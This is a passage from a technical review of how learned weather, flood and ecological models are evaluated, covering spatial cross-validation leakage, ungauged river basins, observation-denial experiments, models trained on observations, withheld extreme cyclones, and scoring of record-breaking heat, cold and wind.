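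The small number of storms limits the evidence from the South Pacific. In Chalumeau and colleagues' 2025 results, the IFS ensemble had the worst average scores in every basin. FGN had the best in nearly all basins, but GenCast was marginally ahead around cyclones in the South Pacific. The South Pacific sample contained three storms, and another basin had only one. If two models were equally good, one would beat the other on all three storms a quarter of the time.

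## Experiments that withhold regions or observations

Comparisons with stations, gauges and buoys show that forecasts are worse in some places than in others, but not why. A bad forecast for Kinshasa could come from a model that never learned how the weather there behaves, or from a poor estimate of the weather when the forecast started. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the data on purpose. Let $M(x)$ be the forecast a model makes from the starting state $x$. Write $x_a$ for the analysis, $x_t$ for the true state at the start and $z$ for the weather that followed. Then

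$$M(x_a)-z=\big[M(x_a)-M(x_t)\big]+\big[M(x_t)-z\big].$$

Forecast error combines the effect of inaccurate initial conditions with the error the model would make from perfect ones. Adding or removing observations at the start of a forecast changes only the effect of the initial conditions. Withholding a region from training changes the model itself, so it mainly tests the error that would remain with perfect initial conditions. Training on observations instead of ERA5 changes both.

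The clearest results come from outside weather forecasting. A model that mapped forests in Central Africa lost almost all its accuracy at sites more than 100 km from its training data. Learned river models often work in basins excluded from training, but most tests keep many nearby gauges in the training data. In simulations for tropical Africa, extra local observations improved forecasts for only a day or two. Most comparable experiments on learned weather models use ERA5 as the data source, the reference, or both.

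### Why neighbouring points leak information

The usual test on unseen data is cross-validation. Researchers divide the data into groups called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. In random cross-validation, they assign points to folds at random. With spatial data, a test point then usually has training points all around it, and nearby places tend to be alike, so a model can score well by in effect copying the neighbours.

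Suppose the correlation between two places halves with every 20 km between them. The best prediction from a single neighbour explains a share of the variance equal to the correlation squared, which is 50% for a neighbour 10 km away, 3% at 50 km and 0.1% at 100 km. With training points every 10 km and test points chosen at random, a model could therefore explain half the variance without having learned anything about what causes the differences. Spatial cross-validation prevents this by withholding whole blocks of the map, or by removing every training point within a set distance of the test point.

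The classic demonstration is *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in five Central African countries to train a model of forest biomass, the weight of living trees per hectare. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its inputs were nine satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

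| Test | Variance explained ($R^2$) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 tonnes per hectare |
| Spatial, 44 blocks | 0.14 | 77.5 tonnes per hectare |
| Predicting the average everywhere | none | 82 tonnes per hectare |

In a second test, Ploton and colleagues removed training data within a growing radius of each test site. The $R^2$ fell from 0.50 with no data removed to about 0.15 at 50 km, and to nearly zero beyond 100 km. A model that received only each site's coordinates did about as well at every radius. The original model had apparently used the satellite and climate data to identify where each site was. Another model could locate a site to within about 25 km from those data alone.

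Ploton and colleagues discarded test sites whose climate or satellite readings fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions do not explain the collapse. Checking the model's errors for spatial patterns, a common diagnostic, would also have missed the problem, because there were none after the random test. The model had a good standard score but almost no ability to predict at a distance, which makes this a clear case of hidden generalization failure.

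Testing on randomly withheld samples is still fair if users only need values close to existing samples. Ploton and colleagues accept that earlier biomass maps may be right, but suspect that the maps are no better than simple interpolation between samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, discuss whether anyone can assess the quality of such global maps, and note that other researchers use them to make further maps, which would carry the errors forward.

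### River basins without gauges

River forecasting allows a cleaner test than weather forecasting because the target is flow measured by a gauge rather than a reanalysis. *Historical hydrometric context and explainable multi-horizon evaluation of a GloFAS-derived discharge product* lacks this advantage because it had no suitable local flow record for the river it studied, near Babahoyo in Ecuador. It therefore claims only to reproduce another model's output, not to predict the river's flow.

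Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges, and countries with a higher GDP tend to have more public data. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) trained an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a running memory of past inputs, on records from 5,680 gauges. Its inputs are weather data and fixed features of each basin, such as size and elevation, but not flow measurements. In the main experiment, they divided the gauges at random into ten folds and also withheld the test years, so the network was never trained on records from the basins used to test it.

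They compared the network with GloFAS, the physics-based global flood system that ECMWF runs. The score was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted floods that happened, with recall $R$, the share of actual floods that the model predicted:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For floods of a size expected every two years, the network scored higher than GloFAS at 70% of gauges. Its five-day forecasts were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. GloFAS had an advantage in the comparison because its developers had calibrated it on some of the test gauges. For five-year floods, the network's average F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific, and GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe.

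Nearing and colleagues also split the gauges in three harder ways. Each removes a different kind of help:

| Split | Folds | What the training data can still contain |
|---|---|---|
| By gauge, at random | 10 | Other gauges on the same river |
| By watershed | 8 | Neighbouring rivers in the same climate |
| By climate zone | 13 | Nearby basins with a different climate |
| By continent | 6 | Similar climates on other continents |

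The headline results come from the random split. Nearing and colleagues' statement that forecasts in Africa can now be about as good as existing ones in Europe therefore applies to African basins for which the network had trained on other African gauges. The random split is a realistic test for a basin near a gauged one. For a basin a thousand kilometres from any gauge, it is probably too easy, while the continental split is too hard because nobody would build a system for Africa without using the African gauges that exist.

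Nearing and colleagues also tried to predict where the forecasts would be reliable. A second model used a basin's features to predict whether the network's score there would be above or below average, and was right 73% of the time. They used a version of this model to map expected skill for 1.03 million basins. But it also learned from gauged basins, so the map is least certain for ungauged basins, where users need it most.

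Leakage can also come from duplicate records, when a random split puts one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood model from ECMWF trained on Caravan, a public collection of 22,371 river gauges from many providers. Taccari and colleagues compared the drainage areas of every pair of gauges and removed 2,007 stations that nearly duplicated another. Even after this cleaning, they tested AIFL only on later years at basins it had trained on, because the shrinking gauge network limits test data as well as training data. So many records end before 2020 that only 2,003 of the 18,588 remaining basins, mostly on larger rivers, could be used to test 2021–2024, and a further split by place would have left too few.

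Several studies from 2026 report scores for basins withheld from training. Most use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the squared-error skill score with a river's average flow as the baseline. *Better data or better architecture?* (Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a median NSE of 0.726 across 531 catchments in the United States, compared with 0.69 for the previous best. Better descriptions of the catchments, mainly from satellite data, helped more than better network designs. The best-performing set of descriptions included the catchments' coordinates, so, as with the forests, part of the gain could come from matching catchments to their neighbours in the training data, unless the folds kept neighbours apart.

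Scores are much lower worldwide. *Learning global river system hydrodynamics with a topology-informed foundation model* (2026) tested the GraphRiverCast network on 1,996 gauges around the world, withholding each one once. Its median NSE was 0.333, compared with 0.213 for an LSTM trained from scratch. Information about which river reaches flow into which accounted for more of the gain than pre-training did. The gap between 0.726 and 0.333 reflects differences in models, weather data and rivers, so it does not measure the effect of sparse gauges.

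Medians can also hide failures. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) divided 480 gauges into two random halves and predicted each half with a model trained on the other. The median $R^2$ was 0.545 but the mean was 0.202, so a minority of stations must have had very poor forecasts.

Learned models may be no better suited to ungauged basins than physical ones. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) reports that a process-based model, built on equations for how water moves through a catchment, matched the accuracy of deep learning in Great Britain, the United States and Australia. The test withheld 10% of the catchments and used the rest for training or model selection. All three regions have many gauges.

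Funato and Sawada (2025), in *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, varied that percentage. They first ran the usual test on 87 Japanese basins with 12 folds, which leaves more than 90% of basins in training. An LSTM had a median NSE of 0.63, ahead of 0.54 for their own system, HYPER, which corrects the average of 43 simple hydrological models. They then fixed 17 test basins and trained on random selections of the others:

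| Basins in training | LSTM, median NSE | HYPER, median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.61 |
| 10 | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| 20 | −0.61 | 0.48 |
| 30 | −1.01 | 0.50 |
| 50 | −0.17 | 0.55 |

When trained on 20 basins, HYPER still worked, while the LSTM did worse than a constant forecast of the average flow. The physical models inside HYPER already describe how rain becomes runoff, so HYPER has less to learn from data.

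The size of the LSTM's collapse is less certain. Funato and Sawada tuned HYPER's settings but took the LSTM's from published code. They also averaged each basin's score over 100 training runs, and since NSE has no lower limit, a few failed runs can pull an average far down. The LSTM scored below HYPER even with 70 basins in training, so the choice of test basins probably matters too. Still, a test that withholds a twelfth of a dense network doesn't show how a model would perform in a country with a handful of gauges.

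Standard evaluations of global weather models do not include even the easier version of this test. GraphCast, for example, was tested on a withheld year, 2018, but in regions that were in its training data. Researchers could leave Africa out of the training loss while still giving the network African weather as input, then score its African forecasts against both ERA5 and station observations. If leaving Africa out made the forecasts worse against ERA5 but better against the stations, that would be strong evidence that the network had been learning errors from ERA5's African values.

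### Adding observations at the start of a forecast

Forecasters have long measured the value of an instrument with observation-denial experiments, in which they leave out its data, rerun the assimilation and the forecast, and compare the results. To judge instruments that do not exist yet, they use pseudo-observations, which are simulated readings from a model or a reanalysis.

Froidevaux's experiments with simulated soundings over tropical Africa withheld observations. They compared six observing networks, some global and some concentrated on Africa, using ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. Dense soundings over tropical Africa alone improved forecasts there for one to two days, but improved rainfall forecasts only slightly. After that, forecasts needed accurate data from the whole tropical belt, because the large waves that shape African weather later in the week begin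 outside the region.

Spacing the soundings about 700 km apart was enough to capture those waves. That would take about 60 sites over Froidevaux's study area, which includes some ocean. Reducing the spacing to about 480 km would take nearly 130. The extra benefit lasted through all seven days of the forecast in Europe but became marginal after about four days in Africa. By then, in Froidevaux's view, the model's own errors limited African forecasts more than the starting state did, so the second bracket of the equation above dominated.

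All of these soundings came from ERA5, so denser networks moved the forecast closer to it. This improves scores measured against ERA5 whether or not ERA5 is right. ICON's early forecasts were too dry, and the dry bias grew with the number of soundings, possibly because the ERA5 state was inconsistent with ICON's physics. The warm bias that Christensen and colleagues found over Ethiopia would probably have done little harm here, since it affected the air at two metres but not the layers above.

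The nearest equivalent for learned models is an experiment by Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. They ran GraphCast, Aurora, FourCastNet V2 and Prithvi WxC (trained on NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis) for 60 days from 1 February 2023. They let the models run freely for the first 30 days, then replaced the temperatures with reanalysis values every six hours and checked whether the winds improved too.

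Satellites provide far more information on temperature than on wind, so in data-sparse regions a model that can infer wind from temperature needs fewer balloon observations. This inference is hardest near the equator, where the Earth's rotation ties wind to temperature only weakly. The table shows the reduction in error for the east–west wind about 5.5 km up, compared with the free run.

| Model | At 2° N | Farther north |
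|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 52% | 33% at 60° N |
| Prithvi WxC | 31% | 44–52% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 6% | 23–35% |
| GraphCast | −8.5% (error grew) | about 15% at 40° N and 60° N |

Diggikar and colleagues found that inserting correct temperatures into GraphCast made its tropical winds worse. When they inserted temperatures at all 37 levels, the run broke down, with winds of nearly 1,900 m/s near the South Pole. Leaving out the top 11 levels prevented the breakdown. They have not established the cause, but correct temperatures combined with uncorrected winds may form a state unlike any in the training data, which would make the input out-of-distribution even though its temperatures are more accurate.

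The percentages are an upper limit on what real observations could achieve, because the inserted fields covered the whole globe and had no noise. They also come from a single start date, and the free runs were easy to beat because they had lost their skill by day 30. The reference was the same reanalysis that supplied the temperatures and trained the model, so a high score shows that a model has learned how wind and temperature are related in ERA5 or MERRA-2. Over the tropics, that relationship depends partly on the physics-based model used to produce the reanalysis.

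Denial tests on learned assimilation systems can have the same weakness. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) removed one satellite instrument at a time from a network that turns observations into an analysis. This generally increased the error against ERA5, but removing some instruments reduced the error in certain variables. The network could have used those instruments' data badly, or the data could have moved the analysis away from ERA5 and closer to the real weather.

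### Starting forecasts from earlier decades

Starting forecasts from earlier decades is a natural data-denial experiment, because far fewer observations of the same places were available in 1980 than in recent years. When Christensen and colleagues did this with GraphCast, they found many extra features in the error maps that they could not explain.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the starting state, because ERA5's estimate for six hours later, which serves as the reference, was also less certain in 1980. A poorer start should make the forecast worse, but sparser observations also make ERA5 easier for the network to imitate, so the score could move either way. The start years were also all in GraphCast's training data, so the runs do not test it on unseen weather.

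The total number of observations does not fully explain forecast failures either. The false warm mornings in Ethiopia depended on when a few stations reported, and they did not become steadily rarer as the global total rose.

A cleaner experiment would thin a recent year's observations to match the 1980 network and rerun the assimilation. Researchers could then run a learned model from both the thinned and the full analysis and score the two forecasts against the same modern measurements. Only the initial conditions would differ, since the weather, the model and the reference measurements would be the same.

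### Models trained on observations

Some learned models avoid starting from a reanalysis. GraphDOP, from ECMWF, also trains without one. As *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains, it takes in recent satellite radiation measurements and in-situ observations, builds an internal representation of the atmosphere, and predicts what instruments will measure later. In simplified form, training minimizes

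$$\mathcal L=\sum_k w_k\,\big(\hat y_k-y_k\big)^2 ,$$

where $y_k$ is a later measurement, $\hat y_k$ the model's prediction of it and $w_k$ a weight. The sum runs over measurements instead of grid points, so ERA5's errors do not enter. But neither does any place without an instrument.

Mozaffari and colleagues' claim that data-dense regions drive training is doubtful for models trained on ERA5 but sound for a model trained on measurements. Unless the weights compensate, Germany, with its many stations, would count for more than all of Africa when such a model learns to predict surface temperature.

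Aardvark Weather has three parts. An encoder turns satellite, station, ship and balloon data into a gridded state, a processor moves that state forward a day at a time, and a decoder converts the result into forecasts for weather stations. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) turned Aardvark into an ensemble by adding random variation to the encoder and processor. Aardvark needs no reanalysis to start a forecast, but Almeida and colleagues still trained those two parts to match ERA5 on the grid, so the model can inherit ERA5's errors in a way that GraphDOP cannot.

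Aardvark's ensemble is less accurate than the IFS ensemble, the best physics-based one. Its CRPS, an error score for probability forecasts, was 71% worse one day ahead and 9–17% worse at ten days. Almeida and colleagues attribute part of the gap to Aardvark's coarse 1.5° grid and small selection of observations, which leaves out aircraft reports.

The evidence from regions with few stations is mixed. At sparsely distributed stations in West Africa and the Pacific, the Aardvark ensemble's temperature forecasts were more useful for decisions than the original model's at every lead time. Its advantage for wind disappeared after the first few days. Over the Pacific, the ensemble's average was less accurate than the original model for temperature two to four days ahead, and for wind at most lead times up to six days. Because these results only compare versions of Aardvark, they do not show whether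 it is better or worse in West Africa than the IFS or a model trained on ERA5.

Researchers can run a denial experiment on a model like Aardvark in a few hours on one graphics processor, by dropping an instrument and rerunning the forecasts. When Almeida and colleagues withheld IASI, an infrared satellite sounder, the part of the ensemble's variance that comes from the encoder rose by 66–84% over the first four days. Withholding all the weather balloons changed it by about 1%. This is weak evidence that new balloon stations in Africa would do little for Aardvark, because the test measured the ensemble's uncertainty rather than its error, and the total variance hardly changed in either case. The network may also make little use of balloons because it failed to learn their value.

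GraphDOP can predict a measurement at any place and time, even where there are no observations, given details such as the coordinates, the height and the angle of the sun. It produces gridded maps by doing this for every point. Satellites also pass over places that have no stations. But there were no thermometer readings from the central Congo Basin to correct the model's surface temperatures there, so its values come from what it learned at stations elsewhere, much as the forest model had to predict biomass far from any surveyed plot.

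Spatial cross-validation can test how well a model forecasts in places where it had no training stations. *OMG-HD* (2024), a model that forecasts from observations, outperformed its baselines at stations withheld from training. In another test, with between 5% and 50% of its input stations hidden, it still beat HRRR, the American high-resolution model, except on temperature and wind at a few lead times. But half of a dense network is still fairly dense, and a withheld station there usually has neighbours. Withholding every station in a large country, as Nearing and colleagues withheld continents, would come closer to conditions in the Congo.

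## Tests on extremes and climates missing from the training data

A learned model can also fail in well-observed places if the weather there is unlike anything in its training data. Researchers test for this by removing the strongest storms from the training set and checking whether the model can still forecast them. They also score forecasts of record-breaking weather and of years warmer than most of the training period.

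Results vary by model and type of weather. A version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones. ECMWF's physics-based forecast beat several learned models on record heat, cold and wind, but newer learned ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat. Some learned models forecast temperatures slightly too low in today's climate. Most of these studies use ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis as the reference, so they tell us more about how models handle unfamiliar weather than about how they perform in places with few observations.

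### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet on edited versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, which understates cyclone intensity, 988 hPa roughly marks a Category 3 storm and 970 hPa a Category 5 storm, the strongest class.

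| Version | Data removed from training |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| Random | A random quarter, but no strong cyclones |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also about a quarter |
| No western Pacific | Moments with such a storm in the tropical western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Moments with such a storm in the tropical North Atlantic |

Each version was trained five times from different random starting values and tested on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each trained model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version.

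The full and random versions forecast the storms' development fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. Forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones barely fell below 980 hPa, and those that started from an already strong storm predicted that it would weaken. All of this version's forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 began with the storm weakening, although the real storm's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day. A few forecasts for other storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the model was becoming unstable.

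These results are strong evidence that a model can fail on weather absent from its training data, even if the reference data are perfect. The missing storms are the only systematic difference between the versions. The random version lost just as much training data, so a smaller training set does not explain the failure. Errors in ERA5 do not explain it either, because every version learned from ERA5 and was scored against it.

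This was also a hidden generalization failure. The three versions had similar RMSEs over the globe and the tropics, and similar skill on weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. The failure barely changes the global score because the storms cover so little area. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. Tripling the error over 0.5% of the globe raises the global RMSE by a factor of only $\sqrt{1+0.005\times 8}\approx1.02$, and the effect of Category 5 storms alone would be smaller still because they are a small share of all cyclones.

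The training data still contained many storms with pressures below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two types of storm. Checking that each variable stayed within its global training range would not have flagged the Category 5 storms as unfamiliar.

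Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, because it took much less compute to train than newer models. They expect the result to hold for other models that learn in the same way, but this has not yet been tested.

### Learning from storms elsewhere

FourCastNet did much better when strong storms from only one ocean basin were missing in the training data. The version without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the full version. The version without strong North Atlantic storms also predicted intensification in that basin. Both were still less accurate than the full version, and Sun and colleagues suggest this is because they had fewer intense storms to learn from. That explanation fits the western Pacific better than the North Atlantic, because the western Pacific supplied about half of the removed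 storms and the North Atlantic only about 9%.

This transfer matters for data-sparse places because it reduces the need for a long local record of extremes. A model could learn how cyclones intensify by training on western Pacific storms, then apply that knowledge to a storm heading for Mozambique, even if few comparable storms had struck there since 1979. But the forecast would still need a good estimate of the storm's starting state. In the experiment, ERA5 supplied that state, and both basins are relatively well observed.

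Transfer also cannot correct an error that ERA5 makes in every region, such as underestimating the strength of cyclones. It requires similar weather, since strong storms outside the tropics did not help.

Rainfall in Dubai in April 2024 may be a real case of such transfer. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that GraphCast predicted this unprecedented rain well. They think a model may be able to forecast a new event if it resembles past extremes in other regions. The title of the study they cite contrasts extrapolation, which means forecasting weather stronger than any in the training data, with translocation, which means forecasting a familiar kind of weather in a new place. Rain that breaks every record in Dubai may be ordinary in a wetter region, so a good forecast of it does not show that GraphCast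 can extrapolate.

StormGen, a model that generates storms, has produced storms stronger than any in its training data, though its task was easier than forecasting. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld from training 96 periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 possible continuations of each withheld storm from its first hours of rain. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

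StormGen was also instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the starting state that a storm would become extreme, as a warning requires. The StormGen test covered a well-observed region and used rain estimates from the American HRRR system as the reference.

Researchers can also simulate extremes that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022), using a weather model that can calculate how each change affects the outcome. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy (2012), but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data. These storms can't be checked against observations, so they can only be as realistic as the model that produced them.

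### Record heat, cold and wind

Extremes within the range of the training data are an easier test than records that require extrapolation. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, distinguishes the two and cites tests in which GraphCast identified extreme heat and cold better than the physics-based HRES at most lead times. But learned models can still fail badly on familiar kinds of weather. In one older comparison for the United States, they beat physics-based models on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves.

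Zhang and colleagues tested forecasts of record-breaking weather. For every grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record, over land outside Antarctica. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can set thousands of these, because neighbouring cells count separately.

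HRES has been compared with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's analysis. Over all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. In record-breaking cases alone, however, HRES was better at almost all lead times, especially short ones. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken.

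The main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis. Zhang and colleagues also scored the versions of the learned models started from ECMWF data against the same analysis as HRES, and HRES again did better. They concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

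However, a record at one place is not necessarily new to a global model. A temperature of 38 °C might be a record in northern Germany but common in Spain. *Beyond the record* makes this point and adds that a state of the atmosphere can be unfamiliar without breaking any record. The tests on records therefore combine extrapolation with relocation, whereas the cyclone experiment separated them.

### The forecaster's dilemma

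Scoring only the cases where an extreme occurred makes even an ideal forecast look too mild. Suppose that, given everything known two days ahead, a day's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A forecast of the mean would be more than 4 °C too low whenever the record was broken.

The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 36 °C. The temperature breaks the record in 2.3% of such cases and then averages 40.7 °C, so the forecast is 4.7 °C too low on average. In cases that break the record by at least 2 °C, the same forecast is 6.6 °C too low on average. The average error grows with the margin even though the forecast could not be improved.

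Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. On cases selected with a threshold $t$, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is no longer the mean $E[Y]$ but

$$E[Y\mid Y>t],$$

which is above the record by definition. A forecaster could do well by predicting a record every day, because the score ignores false alarms.

The dilemma can explain why the learned models' shortfall grew, but it does not fully explain why HRES had lower error. HRES is a single realistic run rather than an average, so without bias or extra information, its random variation would add to its error. In the example above, the RMSE on record days would be 4.8 °C for the average and 5.2 °C for the single run. For HRES to do better, it must overpredict extremes or contain information that the learned forecasts lack, or the learned forecasts must be milder than the true average.

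In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that HRES predicted too many heat records. They compared HRES with three learned models on 2022 data, using ECMWF's analysis as the common reference. The table combines lead times from one to ten days. Zhongwei Zhang, a co-author, also led the original study.

| Model | Heat records missed | False alarms among heat-record forecasts | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed |
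|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% |

HRES missed the fewest heat records but predicted 50% more than occurred. It predicted about the right number of wind records, so overprediction cannot explain its lead on wind. That lead may be partly because learned models usually predict the eastward and northward components of the wind separately. If a 20 m/s wind is equally likely to blow from the west or the south, averaging each component over the two possibilities gives a wind of only 14 m/s.

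The ranking changed with the score. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only observed records. But it did considerably worse than the learned models at longer lead times when they used a weighted squared error, which covers all cases but counts only the part of the error beyond the record. This second score has its own bias, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. For a record threshold $t$, the penalty is $3a^2$ if the forecast is $t+a$ and the observation is $t-a$, and $a^2$ if the two are swapped. A health service would want misses penalised more heavily, since it would rather prepare for a heatwave that never comes than miss one.

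### The weighted potential CRPS

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* proposes a score that depends less on how readily a model predicts extremes. It first converts each single-valued forecast into probabilities with isotonic distributional regression, the method that Cooper and colleagues applied to African rainfall. It then computes the CRPS only above the threshold:

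$$\int_t^\infty\big(\hat F(x)-\mathbf 1[x\ge y]\big)^2\,dx .$$

Here $\hat F$ is the converted forecast and $y$ is the observed value. The average includes days when no record was set, so any probability the forecast places above $t$ on those days counts against it.

With ERA5 as the reference for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES on this score for monthly records of every variable tested, including rain, at every lead time. With ECMWF's analysis as the reference for 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. They concluded that the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes and differ mainly in how well the predicted values match what happens.

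The weighted potential CRPS measures how accurate a model's forecasts could be after correction, not how accurate the original forecasts were. A model that predicted 35 °C before every 42 °C day, and at no other time, could score well. The correction is also fitted to the test cases themselves, whereas a real forecaster would have to learn it from earlier years. Because it adjusts every model to the reference at each grid point, it would also adjust them all to ERA5's errors where ERA5 is wrong.

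### Learned ensembles

Ensembles avoid much of this difficulty because they produce probabilities directly. A good ensemble can assign a 10% chance to a record even when its average is well below the record. Zhang and Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic learned models would have similar limits, but two studies from October 2026 found otherwise for heat.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared forecasts for 2022 from the IFS ensemble and two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 (based on Google DeepMind's FGN) and WeatherGen (based on GenCast). The Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probability) for record heat three days ahead was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for WeatherGen than for the IFS ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of records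 were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

These results use ECMWF's analysis as the reference. Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts at 5,778 weather stations, where the advantage was smaller but still clear. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the IFS's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS. The stations are not a fully independent check, because ECMWF's analysis and ERA5 both use their reports.

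*Beyond the record* tested four learned ensembles in 2022, mainly against ERA5. It measured how far a value exceeded the old record in units of $s$, the standard deviation of that month's highest value from year to year:

$$d=\frac{x-r}{s},$$

where $x$ is the new value and $r$ the old record. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' CRPS above the record was 18–34% lower than that of the IFS for heat. At two units beyond the record, it was 55–62% lower.

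But only 28 cases of heat went that far, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from fewer false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage at the record itself came from cases where no record fell. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it does not show that the model predicts record heat more accurately when it happens. The results for cold were better in this respect, since all four models had smaller errors when the temperature fell far below the old record.

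For wind, three of the four models beat the IFS at the record threshold, but two of them lost their advantage for more extreme winds at longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse than the IFS at a lead time of two days.

The IFS ensemble's apparent error also changed with the reference data. Wessel and colleagues compared it with ECMWF's analysis and found that it predicted too few heat records, with 1.48 observed for each one forecast. *Beyond the record* compared it with ERA5 and found that it predicted about eight times too many at two units beyond the record. The two studies used different thresholds, but both defined records using ERA5, whose climate may also differ slightly from that of the IFS. That mismatch could account for part of the learned models' growing advantage.

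Chalumeau and colleagues' test on 178 cyclones also supports learned ensembles. When scored against ECMWF's analysis, FGN and GenCast outperformed the IFS by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. Both models had strong cyclones in their training data, so this result does not contradict the FourCastNet experiment.

### Weather in a warmer climate

Climate change makes ordinary weather gradually less like the training data. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) tested Pangu-Weather and a version of FourCastNet based on spherical waves, both trained on data centred on the late 1990s. It compared their forecasts for the northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025 with ERA5, over land outside Antarctica and Greenland.

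| Model | Average bias, 2 days | Average bias, 9 days | Hottest tenth, 9 days | Coldest tenth, 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 K | −0.45 K | −0.91 K | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 K | −0.07 K | −0.34 K | +0.12 K |

Landsberg and Barnes found that the forecasts most closely resembled ERA5 temperatures from 15 to 20 years earlier, or 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States. They attribute the larger error at high temperatures to a shortage of modern heat in the training data, which contains two to three times as many comparably cold values as comparably hot ones.

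A uniform cold bias combined with smoothing could produce the same pattern. If a model is too cold by $b$ everywhere and smoothing pulls both extremes towards the middle by $s$, the bias is $-b-s$ for the hottest values and $-b+s$ for the coldest. With $b$ and $s$ both about 0.45 K, this gives −0.9 K and zero, close to FourCastNet's results. The figures therefore support a general cold bias more strongly than a particular difficulty with heat.

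The estimate of 15 to 20 years is also less certain than the cold bias itself. At nine days, Pangu-Weather was too warm over parts of Asia, which offset cold errors in other places when temperatures were averaged. But a forecast that is too warm cannot match a period later than the present, because ERA5 contains no future data. Averaging the best-matching years across places would therefore make the forecasts seem to resemble an earlier climate than their average temperature suggests.

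The forecasts started from the American GFS analysis rather than ERA5, so differences between the two could cause some of the bias. Landsberg and Barnes compared the models with a baseline that repeated the temperature from nine days earlier, and the baseline showed no such lag. But it used ERA5 data, so it does not test the effect of starting from GFS. Scoring a physics-based forecast started from the same GFS states would test that effect.

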